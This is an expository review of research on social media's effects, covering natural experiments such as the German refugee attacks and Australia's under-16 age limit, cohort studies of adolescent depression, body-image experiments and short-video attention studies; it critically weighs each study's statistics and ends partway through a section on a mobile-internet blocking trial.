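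Timing provides a little evidence about the role of social media. In Italy, Germany and Britain, early broadband reduced turnout because people turned from news to entertainment, and no party gained much. From 2008, as social media spread, broadband in Italy began to help the populist Five Star Movement. But the financial crisis began at the same time and gave voters another reason to leave the old parties. The effect of 3G on trust stayed fairly constant from 2008 to 2017, while platforms increasingly relied on machine-learned ranking. If ranking were the main cause, the effect should have grown.

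None of these outcomes measures polarization, since a voter can distrust the government without hating the other side. Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions about whether social media increased or reduced polarization. Levi Boxell and colleagues, for example, found in 2017 that polarization had grown most among the oldest Americans, who used social media least.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

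About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016, and campaign groups recorded 3,335 incidents against them between January 2015 and early 2017, from vandalism to arson and assault. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, asked whether Facebook helped spread this violence. To measure how heated the national debate was, they counted the posts about refugees each week on the Facebook page of the far-right AfD. They also calculated what share of each town's population was active on the page.

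In weeks with many anti-refugee posts, attacks on refugees increased more in towns with more users of the AfD's Facebook page. Those towns may have had more people ready to attack refugees even without Facebook, so Müller and Schwarz looked at what happened when Facebook or the local internet failed. These outages cut people off from the posts without changing a town's politics. During them, the extra attacks in towns with more AfD users disappeared.

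The economist Tyler Cowen sharply criticized an earlier draft in *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018). He pointed out that events such as the sexual assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve could have caused both the posts and the attacks. He also objected to measuring general Facebook use by activity on the German page for Nutella, the chocolate spread. The page had about 22,000 interactions across 4,466 municipalities, an average of about five each. Carlo Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that the measure was only meant to give a sense of genuine Facebook use. The 2019 draft uses the Nutella measure to check results from the AfD page.

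The more important dispute is about internet outages, which did not consistently reduce attacks by themselves. Cowen thought this appeared to exonerate Facebook. Müller and Schwarz think it supports their argument, because it suggests that would-be attackers weren't just busy fixing their internet connections. There are probably too few data to support either conclusion. The draft's summary statistics imply about 300 local outages, each counted as one municipality for one week. At the average rate, about two attacks would be expected across all of them. The nationwide Facebook failures are more informative because they affected weeks in which about 270 attacks would normally occur, but there were only nine such weeks.

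Ben Thompson, a technology analyst whom Cowen quotes, argued that a filter bubble is supposed to change people's beliefs over years, so a brief outage shouldn't matter much. If it does, Facebook may be acting more like a telephone, through which people already willing to attack find and encourage each other. Müller and Schwarz accept part of this, since they claim only that Facebook helps turn hatred into violence, not that it creates the hatred. The abstract of the published version of *Fanning the flames of hate* (2021) adds that right-wing posts were narrower and more loaded than news reports, which fits an echo chamber but doesn't show that Facebook's ranking of posts was responsible.

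Later evidence supports a link between online hatred and violence. Germany's NetzDG law, passed in 2017, threatened platforms with large fines for failing to remove plainly illegal posts. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that the law reduced attacks on refugees in towns with more far-right Facebook users. Facebook remained available there, so this result doesn't depend on outages. Studies of Twitter and of VK, a Russian network, have also linked the spread of social media to hate crime.

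### Australia's minimum age

On 10 December 2025 Australia began requiring ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The law lets them choose how to check ages, and under-16s may still view anything a platform shows without an account.

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 436 adolescents just before the law took effect and 408 of them again about three months later. More than 85% of those under 16 had used a restricted platform in the previous week, most of them through their own accounts. The most common age check was to ask them their age. Among under-16s still on the platforms, 15–19% used an account with false details and 2–3% hid their location with a VPN or similar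 tool.

| Age at follow-up | Any social media daily, before → after | A restricted platform daily, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | 51% → 49% | 60% → 52% |
| 14–15 | 78% → 69% | 77% → 65% |
| 16 and over | 80% → 89% | 89% → 85% |

The difference-in-differences estimate of the law's effect depends heavily on which of the two questions is used. On the first, daily use fell by 9 points among 14–15-year-olds and rose by 9 among older teenagers, which suggests that the law reduced it by 18 points. On the second, it fell by 12 points in the younger group and 4 in the older, which suggests a reduction of 8 points. Neither estimate is reliable, because the older group had about 100 members and gave inconsistent answers to the two questions.

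Barnes and colleagues also planned a regression discontinuity test, which compares people just below an age limit with people just above it. They found no significant jump in daily use at 16, but only 87 participants were close enough to that age to be included. The plausible range for the effect was −92 to +83 percentage points, so the result is compatible with almost any effect. It therefore doesn't support news reports that the law "had no effect". The study does provide solid evidence that most under-16s were still on the platforms.

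Newer results are similar. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. By July 2026, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024. This comparison could miss a reduction caused by the ban if use would otherwise have grown over those two and a half years. In June, Shepparton News reported little sign that cyberbullying or image-based abuse had declined. CNA's *Australia's social media ban turns one, but most teens are still online* (2026) reports that, as the law reached its first anniversary, the government accused the platforms of deliberately complying slowly to discourage other countries from copying it.

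Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association*, concludes that "a simple ban is ineffective". That is a fair description of the enforcement so far. It says almost nothing about whether teenagers would be better off without social media, because so few have left. The share of under-16s using any restricted platform fell by only about 9 points. Suppose the law caused all of that fall, and each teenager who left gained 0.06 SD in mood, as adults did when they quit Facebook in the 2020 trial. The average gain would then be:

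0.09 × 0.06 = 0.005 SD

A study would need more than a million teenagers to reliably detect a benefit this small. A survey of 400 would not detect even a benefit four times as large. If teenagers stay on an app mainly because their friends do, a law that removes one in eleven teenagers leaves the rest with the same reason to stay.

Barnes and colleagues planned another survey for December 2026. They expect the law to work best on children who haven't yet started using social media, so its full effects may take a decade to appear. In a commentary quoted in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*, Amrit Kaur Purba pointed out that passing a restriction is not the same as enforcing it. Australia's regulator is investigating how well the platforms have complied, and stricter checks could make later surveys more informative.

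### Many changes at once

Natural experiments can follow whole communities for years, but the events they rely on rarely change only one thing.

| Event | What changed together | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook reaches a college | Profiles, friend lists, pictures of classmates | No ranked feed, and few smartphones |
| 3G reaches a region | Mobile web, video, social media, messaging, advertising | Existing television, newspapers and home internet |
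| Facebook fails for a time | Feed, groups, messages, advertising | The rest of the internet |
| Australia's age limit | Accounts on ten platforms | Smartphones, messaging apps, viewing without an account |

None of these events switched a ranking algorithm or its advertising on or off without changing anything else. Twitter came closest when it kept some users on a chronological feed, but the published study of them measured only which politicians they saw. Asking the same users about their mood and politics would have shown how years of ranking affect individuals, but not communities, because their friends had the ranked feed.

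Britain announced an age limit for social media in June 2026, and France's National Assembly has voted for a limit of 15. If countries enforce these limits from different dates, researchers will be able to compare whole generations much as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges. Those comparisons would measure the effect of losing an account. To isolate the algorithm's effect, a government would have to turn off the ranking in some places before others while letting teenagers keep their accounts.

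## Surveys and cohort studies of depression

When there is no launch or ban to serve as a natural experiment, researchers mostly rely on surveys. They ask young people how long they spend on social media and how they feel, then check whether the answers are related. There are now thousands of these studies, and in nearly all of them heavy users have worse mental health than light users. But researchers who analyse the same answers disagree about whether the link is alarming or trivial.

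### One survey, thousands of analyses

Suppose a survey has four measures of screen use and six of wellbeing. A researcher can study girls, boys or both together, and can adjust for family background in two ways. That makes 4 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 144 reasonable analyses, and a researcher who wants publicity can report only the most striking result. Specification-curve analysis is meant to prevent this. Researchers run every defensible analysis, or a large sample of them, rank the results, and report the median and the spread.

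In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski applied this method to three surveys of more than 350,000 British and American adolescents. They found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, and that regularly eating potatoes had almost as negative a link with wellbeing. They judged the link with technology use too small to justify a change in policy.

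Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2022 with the same code but a narrower set of media and outcomes. Haidt and Rausch (2026) explain in *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to cause changes* that the original analysis had combined all digital media, and that its measures of wellbeing included whether a child was restless, obedient or willing to share treats. The new analysis covered only social media and only symptoms such as anxiety and depression. The typical standardised link was then about −0.20 for girls and −0.04 for boys. For girls, this means that those whose use was one standard deviation (SD) above average had mental health about 0.20 SD below average.

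The middle result of a specification curve depends on how many questionnaire items cover each topic, because every combination of measures gets equal weight. If twenty items are about behaviour and five are about mood, most combinations will be about behaviour. The method is meant to stop researchers from picking the group and outcome with the strongest link after seeing the results, but Twenge and Haidt had a reason to pick theirs beforehand, since their theory was about depression in girls. Their figure is a fair answer to the narrower question of how strong the link is for that group and outcome. For boys, even the narrower analysis found a link of the size that Orben and Przybylski had called too small.

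Averaging across outcomes can hide a link in reviews too. Jeff Hancock and colleagues combined 226 studies in 2022 and found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and overall wellbeing, but correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. The overall figure was near zero because it also included outcomes such as social wellbeing, some of which must have been better among heavier users.

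### From a correlation to a risk

A correlation of 0.13 explains only 1.7% of the variation (0.13 squared), but it can also be expressed as a difference in risk. Suppose that use and symptoms both follow a bell curve, and that the 15% of adolescents with the worst symptoms count as depressed. A heavy user is someone one standard deviation above average in use, and a light user is someone one standard deviation below.

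If the correlation is 0.13, heavy users' symptoms average 0.13 SD above the mean and light users' 0.13 SD below it. The cut-off for depression is 1.04 SD above the mean, which is 0.91 SD above the heavy users' average and 1.17 SD above the light users'. About 18% of heavy users and 12% of light users therefore score above the cut-off. The table shows the same calculation for the other figures in the dispute.

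| Correlation | Variation explained | Light users depressed | Heavy users depressed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 (Orben and Przybylski's upper limit) | 0.4% | 13.5% | 16.5% | 1.2 |
| 0.13 (Hancock's review, depression) | 1.7% | 12.0% | 18.0% | 1.5 |
| 0.20 (Twenge's reanalysis, girls) | 4% | 10.3% | 19.7% | 1.9 |

Social media use can explain only 4% of the differences in depression between girls even when heavy users have nearly double the risk. The first figure is small because most depressed girls are depressed for other reasons. The second would still matter a great deal if social media use were causing the depression. But if loneliness causes both heavy use and depression, cutting heavy users' hours would prevent none of the nine extra cases per hundred.

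Comparing more extreme groups gives larger ratios. Haidt and Rausch calculate one from published figures for 14-year-olds in the UK Millennium Cohort Study, which was among the surveys that Orben and Przybylski analysed. Girls who used social media for more than five hours a day were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as those who used it for less than one. Haidt and Rausch point out that the same ratio for the poorest fifth of families compared with the richest was only 1.22. But these ratios aren't adjusted for anything else, and heavy users may differ from light users in family life, friendships and earlier mental health.

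In a survey of 100,991 Australian students, described in HealthDay's *Moderate social media use tied to the best well-being outcomes in teens* (2026), Singh and colleagues found that among girls in grades 7 to 9, the heaviest social media users had about three times the odds of low wellbeing that moderate users had. Among boys in grades 10 to 12, those who used no social media had three times the odds that moderate users had. Abstaining is a less likely explanation for the boys' low wellbeing than other differences, such as having few friends to contact. Heavy users may also differ from moderate users in other ways that affect their wellbeing.

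### Comparing people and tracking one person

Cohort studies survey the same children repeatedly, so researchers can see whether social media use or depression came first. They can also check whether a child who uses social media more than usual later feels worse than usual. The answer can differ from what they would find by comparing different children.

| | Daily hours, first year | Symptom score, first year | Daily hours, second year | Symptom score, second year |
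|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Beth | 4 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

In both years, Beth uses social media more than Anna and is more depressed. Between the two years, Anna's use doubles and Beth's falls, but neither girl's symptoms change. Something stable, such as an unhappy home, could explain why Beth both uses social media more and has more symptoms.

For *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026) followed 1,195 children in Melbourne and adjusted for each child's earlier symptoms, sleep, bullying, parental support and social media use. Across ages 12 to 18, about six more per 100 adolescents had high depressive symptoms a year later among those who used social media for more than two hours a day than among those who used it for less than one hour (plausible range 2.7 to 9.9).

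The difference was largest at ages 12 and 13: 10.8 per 100 for girls and 7.2 for boys. For girls, this implies a rise from about 15 in 100 to 26. This may mean younger children are more vulnerable. But use of more than two hours a day was rare at 12 and common among girls by 17, so the heavy users at 12 were a more unusual group, and adjustment may have missed some of what made them unusual. The study also grouped non-users with light users, so it can't show whether a ban would do more good than a limit.

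In *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, Nagata, Otmar and colleagues (2025) used four yearly surveys of 11,876 American children who were 9 or 10 at the start. They estimated each child's usual level of social media use and of depressive symptoms, then tested whether a departure from the usual level of one predicted a later departure in the other. This removes the influence of anything about a child that stays the same.

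When children's social media use rose one SD above their usual level, their symptoms the following year were 0.07 to 0.09 SD higher than usual. This held for the second and third years of the study but not the first, when most children barely used social media. A rise in symptoms didn't predict later use. After Nagata and colleagues adjusted for family circumstances, children who generally used social media more were no more depressed than the others, the reverse of Anna and Beth's case.

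Parents reported the symptoms and children reported their hours online, so a child's tendency to answer questions negatively can't have created the link. But tracking the same child over time doesn't rule out causes that also change over time. Early puberty or the loss of a close friend, for example, may lead a child to spend more time online and later to become depressed.

### Does depression lead to more use?

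Other cohort studies conflict with this one. Nagata and colleagues cite an Australian study of 10- to 17-year-olds that used the same type of model and found no link in either direction. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use predicts increases in early adolescents' depressive symptoms* (2026) cites an eight-year study in which time on social media didn't predict changes in a person's depression. In the paper's own sample, the predictor of worsening symptoms was how strongly children reacted to comparing themselves with people who seemed better off.

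The largest review gives more support to the idea that social media use comes before depression. It covered 153 longitudinal studies and found that higher use was consistently associated with depression, especially in early adolescence, according to epocrates' *Social media use tied to health and development risks in youth* (2026). An average over so many studies is stronger evidence than any one of them, but it has the weaknesses they share, above all unmeasured differences between heavy and light users.

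Compulsive use of social media seems to matter more than hours of use. Remondi, La Tona and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Longitudinal Associations Between Problematic Social Media Use and Emotional Symptoms*, surveyed 1,562 Italian adolescents three times in a year. They measured signs of addiction, such as failing to cut down, rather than time spent. Adolescents whose use was generally more compulsive also generally had more emotional symptoms (correlation 0.36). Within each person, a rise in compulsive use predicted a later rise in symptoms (0.16 SD), and a rise in symptoms predicted a later rise in compulsive use (0.18 to 0.19 SD), which suggests that each worsens the other.

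Part of the link may come from the addiction scale itself, which includes a question about using social media to forget personal problems. People with more problems are more likely to say yes. A Dutch study that Nagata and colleagues cite makes a fairer comparison, because it measured both compulsive use and how often the same adolescents viewed posts or sent messages. Only compulsive use predicted worse mental health a year later.

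### The case for the prosecution

Haidt and Rausch bring such studies together in a chapter of the *World Happiness Report 2026*, published by Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre. They present their argument as the prosecution's case in a trial and distinguish two questions. The "product safety question" is whether ordinary use puts adolescents at substantially higher risk of mental illness or serious direct harm, such as sexual blackmail. The "historical trends question" is whether the spread of social media in the early 2010s was a major cause of the rise in adolescent depression that followed. The answer could be yes to the first and no to the second, because a product can injure many people without explaining a national trend.

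They offer seven lines of evidence that social media is unsafe:

1. surveys of young people, including the companies' own;
2. surveys of parents, teachers and clinicians;
3. company documents and statements by insiders;
4. surveys that compare heavy and light users at one time;
5. cohort studies;
6. trials in which people cut down;
7. natural experiments, such as Facebook's spread through American colleges.

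Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide what is more likely than not, as in a civil trial. They argue that making children wait until 16 for a social media account would do little harm, whereas wrongly declaring social media safe could harm millions. This is a reasonable standard for policy, though waiting would do more harm if moderate use helps some teenagers.

The first two lines of evidence are people's opinions about causes. In a Pew survey, 25% of American teenage girls and 14% of boys said social media harmed their mental health. Haidt and Rausch compare such testimony to that of someone with a food allergy, who can link a reaction to a meal because it follows quickly and happens repeatedly. The comparison works for a miserable evening after a cruel comment, but less well for depression that develops over months. Adults' testimony is even weaker. In a survey of 2,889 American educators,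 84% said social media contributed to students' mental health problems, but 92% said the same about a lack of parental involvement.

The seven lines of evidence are also less independent than Haidt and Rausch claim. Parents, teachers and teenagers follow the same news about social media, and many of the surveys and cohort studies use similar questions about mood and hours of use. Agreement among the seven lines is less convincing because they may share the same errors.

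Haidt and Rausch argue that a small average effect can matter, using an improvement of 0.22 SD in wellbeing from trials of cutting down on social media. On a common scale with an average of 51 and an SD of 7, scores below 41 suggest clinical depression. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 SD would reduce the share below 41 from 7.7% to 5.0%, a fall of about a third. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a brief trial's effect would last and would be as large for people near the cut-off as for everyone else. Adults who left Facebook in 2020 reported an improvement of only 0.06 SD, which would reduce the share to 6.8%, a fall of about a ninth.

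### What the critics reply

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, gave the best-known reply in *Nature* in 2024. She argued that where studies find links over time, they suggest that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited don't support this. They say that one measured email and messaging more than social media, another found no path from distress to later use, and the third, by Taylor Heffer and colleagues, found effects in both directions. Heffer's team, however, reported that social media use did not predict later depression, and that depression predicted later use only in adolescent girls.

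Odgers' claim is harder to defend as a general rule now that, in newer cohorts, Nagata and colleagues have found the opposite pattern and Remondi and colleagues have found both. Her broader argument has held up better. She warned that blaming social media for the rise in American teenagers' distress could distract from other possible causes, such as violence, economic hardship and the opioid epidemic. Cohort studies can't rule these out, because they compare young people who all live through the same period.

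Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski's reply to Haidt and Rausch appears in the next chapter, *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (2026). It examines three prominent reports by scientific organisations on social media and adolescent mental health. The reports cited similar kinds of research but shared less than 1% of their sources, and they reached different conclusions. Haidt and Rausch rely partly on the US Surgeon General's warnings. *World Happiness, Anglo Youth Decline, & Social Media*, a critical post on the Replication Index blog, interprets the reply as evidence that the Surgeon General's report was biased and the American Psychological Association's even more so. If the reports are biased, their conclusions could still be true, but the number of official bodies supporting a conclusion would be poor evidence for it.

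### Where young people became unhappier

If social media drove the decline in young people's wellbeing, the decline should be largest where they use it most. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, another chapter of the Oxford report, using Gallup interviews in which respondents rated their lives from 0 to 10.

| Region | Change in under-25s' ratings, 2006–2011 to 2020–2025 | Under-25s who used social media in the past month, 2022 |
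|---|---|---|
| US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | −0.81 | 95.5% |
| UK and Ireland | −0.42 | 99.7% |
| Western Europe | −0.31 | 96.0% |
| Latin America | +0.26 | 90.3% |

Almost every young person in these regions used social media by 2022, yet their wellbeing fell sharply in some places and rose in others. Helliwell and colleagues estimate that longer hours of use in the US explain only 8% of the larger fall in wellbeing among girls there, and 5% among boys. They used the link between hours and happiness found in Britain and Ireland, because the American survey didn't ask about life satisfaction. If social media does more harm per hour in America, they have underestimated how much of the fall it explains.

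English-language content might do more harm than other content, which would explain why the decline was smaller in French-speaking Quebec than in the rest of Canada. But wellbeing fell about twice as much in the four countries in the table's first row as in Britain and Ireland, where young people can see much the same posts. Social media could also have harmed Latin Americans while something else, such as rising incomes, outweighed the harm.

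Haidt and Rausch describe a much more general decline. They cite PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, in which life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. Helliwell and colleagues report that under-25s in 85 of 136 countries are happier than they were about twenty years ago. Both findings can be true, because the surveys cover different ages, countries and periods, but a three-year fall among 15-year-olds is not the same as a worldwide decline in young people's happiness.

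In the 2022 PISA survey, 15-year-olds who used social media for less than an hour a day were on average the most satisfied with their lives, and satisfaction fell as hours increased, especially among girls. Across 47 countries, the correlation between hours and satisfaction was −0.08 for girls and −0.02 for boys. For girls in Britain and Ireland, it was stronger, at −0.14. Across all 47 countries, girls' sense of belonging at school had a correlation of 0.34 with their satisfaction, about four times as strong as that of social media use. Helliwell and colleagues think both correlations overstate the causal effects, since unhappy students may withdraw from school and spend more time online.

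### Which platforms, in Latin America

Surveys in Latin America asked about individual platforms. After adjusting for income and other circumstances, Helliwell and colleagues found that people in Mexico who used WhatsApp and Facebook more often in 2021 were more satisfied with their lives. People who used X, Instagram and TikTok more often had more negative emotions and more mental health problems. The benefits associated with use shrank as use increased, and for some of these three platforms the link became negative at high levels of use.

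Helliwell and colleagues call WhatsApp and Facebook "social connection" platforms and X, Instagram and TikTok "algorithmic content" platforms. Facebook also has a ranked feed, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of ranking. WhatsApp users mostly exchange messages with people they know, so the comparison may reflect the value of contact with friends and family more than any harm from an algorithm. Only 10–17% of Mexicans used X, Instagram or TikTok, compared with 61% for Facebook, and the two groups of users probably differed in ways that the survey did not measure.

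In a second survey, of 17 Latin American countries, the difference was less stark. Use of the algorithmic platforms was significantly linked to lower life satisfaction in one country and to higher life satisfaction in six. The link was significantly more favourable for the social platforms than for the algorithmic ones in five countries, and significantly less favourable in none.

### What the surveys measure

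Nearly all these studies rely on people's own estimates of their hours of use. In PISA, students' estimates for seven online activities add up to more than three times the total they gave elsewhere in the survey, partly because people do several things at once. Vijayakumar and colleagues note that adolescents tend to underreport their social media use.

Random errors in reported hours make the link with depression look weaker than it is. If the true correlation is 0.20 and half the variation in reported hours is error, surveys will find only about 0.14. But errors can also create a link, because unhappy teenagers may feel that they waste more time online and so report more hours. This may be happening, since the review of 153 studies found stronger links with depression in self-reported and parent-reported measures.

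Hours of use also don't show what people saw. A girl who spends two hours watching diet videos and one who spends two hours joking with her cousins would both report two hours. Neither the Melbourne study nor the one by Nagata and colleagues recorded the content. The Melbourne data also cover 2014 to 2021, when the platforms and how adolescents used them changed considerably.

Very few studies separate algorithmic use from other use. In *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), a commentary on the Oxford report, the Happier Lives Institute observes that most of that report's evidence is correlational or concerns internet use in general. Researchers could ask the children in a cohort to donate their viewing records, which would show how much time each child spent on recommended posts and how much on messages or posts from friends. They could then test whether a child's mood worsens after months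 with more recommended posts, even when total hours stay the same.

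## Studies of body image, attention and critical thinking

Surveys of hours online don't show what people saw. In laboratory experiments, researchers choose what people see and test them straight afterwards. These experiments bear on the common complaints that social media makes people dislike their bodies, shortens their attention spans and weakens their critical thinking. The evidence on attention is quite different from the evidence on critical thinking, although commentators often lump the two together as "brain rot".

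### Idealised bodies

Psychologists usually explain the complaint about body image with social comparison theory, which Leon Festinger proposed in 1954. It holds that people judge themselves against others when they have no objective standard, as with attractiveness. According to *Comparative effects of Facebook and conventional media on body image dissatisfaction* (Cohen and Blaszczynski, 2015), the theory predicts that people are more likely to compare themselves with those who resemble them. A flattering photograph of a classmate on social media might therefore hurt more than one of a film star.

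In a typical experiment, reported in *Social media and body dissatisfaction in young adults*, Castellanos Silva and Steins (2023) showed 226 people, four-fifths of them women, three minutes of Instagram images. Those who saw conventional beauty ideals became less satisfied with their bodies, while those who saw a variety of body types became more satisfied. The difference between the groups therefore includes both the harm from the first set of images and the benefit from the second. Caruana, Wertheim and colleagues (2019) used a more neutral comparison in an experiment on 144 young women, reported in *Abstracts from the 17th annual conference* of a society for eating disorder specialists. Women who saw objectified images of other women became more dissatisfied than those who saw images unrelated to appearance. A short media literacy lesson beforehand reduced the effect.

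Videos give similar but less consistent results. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* (2026) reviews 22 experiments and quasi-experiments on TikTok content. Women were less satisfied with their bodies after workout videos, posing videos or videos of thin dancers than after control videos. Videos of what someone eats in a day increased viewers' preoccupation with their weight and, in some cases, their urge to vomit. But in a trial of 120 young women summarised in *A Double‐Edged Sword Perspective on Young Australians' Use of Social Media*, exercise videos led to more comparison and worse mood than art videos, though not to greater body dissatisfaction. In *#SexyBodyPositive*, sexualised videos with a body-positive message did not harm the body image of 316 young Italian women. TikTok's effect on body image could therefore depend on which videos people watch.

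### Small on average, larger for some

*Have You Taken the A4 Challenge?* is a study of a Chinese trend in which women compared their waists with a sheet of paper. It summarises two older meta-analyses. One, by Heather Hausenblas and colleagues, pooled experiments that measured people before and after they saw idealised images.

| Participants | Change in body dissatisfaction |
|---|---|
| All | +0.03 SD (not significant) |
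| General samples | −0.03 SD |
| People at risk of an eating disorder | +0.34 SD |

If about one participant in six was at risk, we would expect an average near zero, since 0.16 × 0.34 + 0.84 × (−0.03) is about 0.03. The other meta-analysis, by Christopher Ferguson, found a correlation of only 0.07 between media exposure and women's body dissatisfaction, but 0.26 among women who were already dissatisfied.

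An earlier meta-analysis by Lisa Groesz and colleagues found a clearer harm. According to *#ForYou?*, it compared people who saw thin models with people who saw larger models or objects. This choice of comparison may explain part of the disagreement, because dissatisfaction can fall in the comparison group, as it did in Castellanos Silva and Steins' experiment. In Groesz's meta-analysis too, the effects were largest in vulnerable people.

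That matters for recommender systems because vulnerable people may also see the most harmful content. Test accounts that linger on videos about body image are soon shown more of them, and the girls who told Meta that Instagram made their body image worse were among those who already had body image issues. None of these laboratory experiments tested this feedback, since the researchers picked the images. In a follow-up nine weeks after one of the TikTok experiments, participants who had more disordered eating at the start had engaged more with videos about restrictive eating, so existing symptoms explain at least part of the link between disordered eating and such videos.

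The other evidence on lasting effects is mixed. A Dutch study cited in *Effects of Social Media and Smartphone Use on Body Esteem* found that adolescents who used social media more often were more dissatisfied with their bodies 18 months later. But Nguyen, Walters and colleagues pooled studies of short videos in *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (2025) and found no correlation between watching them and body image. They suggest the variety of content explains this. *The impact of social media on body image and weight-change behaviors* (2026) likewise concludes that the type of content influences dieting and other weight-related behaviour more than hours of use do.

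Trials in which young people cut down on social media give better evidence, but only about effects over a few weeks. In 2023 Helen Thai and colleagues published a trial of 220 students aged 17 to 25 who had symptoms of anxiety or depression. Half of them had to limit social media on their phones to an hour a day for three weeks. This group averaged 78 minutes a day, against 188 in the control group, and came to feel better about their looks and weight. In a smaller trial that Jennifer Mills and colleagues published in 2024, young women who took a week off social media also became more satisfied with their bodies. Participants in both trials knew they had cut down, so some of the improvement may come from expecting it.

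The complaint about body image is the best supported of the three. Idealised images make some women feel worse about their bodies, at least briefly, and spending less time on social media seems to help. We don't know how much of this is due to ranking, because people can also find such images by following their friends.

### Forgetting what you meant to do

Research on short videos often tests prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later, such as taking a pill after dinner. Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues (2023), in *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, had 60 German speakers decide whether strings of letters were real words. Whenever the word for blue, purple or green appeared, they had to press a special key instead. Halfway through, each participant spent a ten-minute break resting, scrolling through Twitter, watching one YouTube video or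 watching TikTok.

The TikTok group remembered to press the special key for about 13 of the 16 colour words (80%) before the break and about 8 (49%) afterwards. They recognised real words as well as before. The other three groups showed no significant change in either task.

Chiossi and colleagues suspect that the combination of video and rapid switching between subjects is the cause, since Twitter has the switching and YouTube has the video. Barton and Smyth (2025), in *Context-switching in short-form videos*, tested the switching more directly by letting some people swipe through short videos freely and limiting how often others could swipe. Zhai, Guo and Wang (2026), in *The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory*, compared 40 minutes of short videos with 40 minutes of long ones. Their first experiment gave some groups several cues to remember, and their second used a single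 cue word.

| Experiment | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chiossi and colleagues | 60 | 80% → 49% correct after TikTok |
| Barton and Smyth | 45 | Worse after free swiping, better after limited swiping |
| Zhai and colleagues, first experiment | 106 | 47% correct after short videos, 62% after long ones |
| Zhai and colleagues, single cue word | 64 | 51% and 60% (not significant) |

Three teams found worse memory after short videos. Their agreement is encouraging, but each experiment has problems. Chiossi and colleagues had each person either rest or use the app that person used most, instead of assigning platforms at random, so the TikTok group consisted of regular TikTok users. This group may have been different from the start. It got 80% right before its break, while the resting and Twitter groups got about 95% and 98% after theirs. A difference at the start doesn't explain why the TikTok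 group's score fell so far, but regular TikTok users might react to a break differently from other people.

The groups also had only about 15 people each, so any significant result probably exaggerates the effect. Barton and Smyth's result is odd, because there is no obvious reason why a limited number of short videos should improve memory. Practice at the task could have helped, but the free-swiping group had the same practice.

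Zhai and colleagues expected short videos to harm only memory that demands close attention, but the effect was about the same for an easier task. They concluded from the second experiment that having a single cue reduces the harm. But the margin of error runs from roughly 8 points in favour of short videos to 26 points against them, so the harm could be just as large as before. They also excluded people who had completely forgotten the memory task, although the experiment was meant to measure forgetting.

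Even if the effect is real, these experiments can't show that it lasts, because participants took the tests immediately after the videos. *Swiping Disrupts Switching* (2025), an experiment on 72 students, found signs that short videos interfere with preparing for a change of task, but describes the effect as possibly temporary. Such tests also can't establish whether years of watching short videos cause permanent harm.

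### Who watches short videos?

Commentators usually rely on correlations to claim lasting harm. Nguyen and colleagues combined 71 studies with 98,299 participants and found that people who engaged more with short videos had worse attention (a correlation of −0.38), weaker impulse control (−0.41) and slightly worse mental health (−0.21). Jonathan Haidt described what is happening as "the global destruction of the human ability to pay attention".

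In *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain*, an article for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Brown (2025) replies that only 14 of the 71 studies measured cognition and that all 14 took place in China. The correlations also depended on how the studies measured short-video use.

| Measure of use | Correlation with cognition | Correlation with mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent watching | −0.20 | −0.10 (not significant) |
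| Signs of addiction | −0.37 | −0.32 |
| Emotional attachment to the app | −0.55 | −0.14 |

Brown argues that if the videos caused the harm, viewing time should matter more. This is a fair point, though people estimate their hours badly, which makes any link with time look weaker. A correlation of −0.20 isn't trivial either, since it is as strong as the link between social media and girls' mental health that Haidt considers alarming.

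The larger figures are harder to interpret. Addiction scales typically include questions about whether people have tried to stop and failed, and tests of impulse control measure how well people can stop themselves. Scores on the two would be correlated even if the videos had no effect on anyone.

The same problem arises with viewing time, because impulsive people may both watch more and concentrate less. Only 48% of the studies in the review controlled for any confounding variables, and about 10% controlled for other social media use. Nguyen and colleagues also mention a 2024 study by Lin and others, in which heavier viewers had poorer sustained attention, but a longer experiment found no significant change after people watched short videos.

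### Two weeks without mobile internet

For *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 American and Canadian iPhone users, with an average age of 32, who agreed to let an app block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and use computers. About half started the block at once, and the rest waited two weeks.

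Only 266 participants set up the block, and 119, about a quarter of those who had agreed to do so, kept it on for at least ten of the 14 days. Average phone use still fell by half in the first group.

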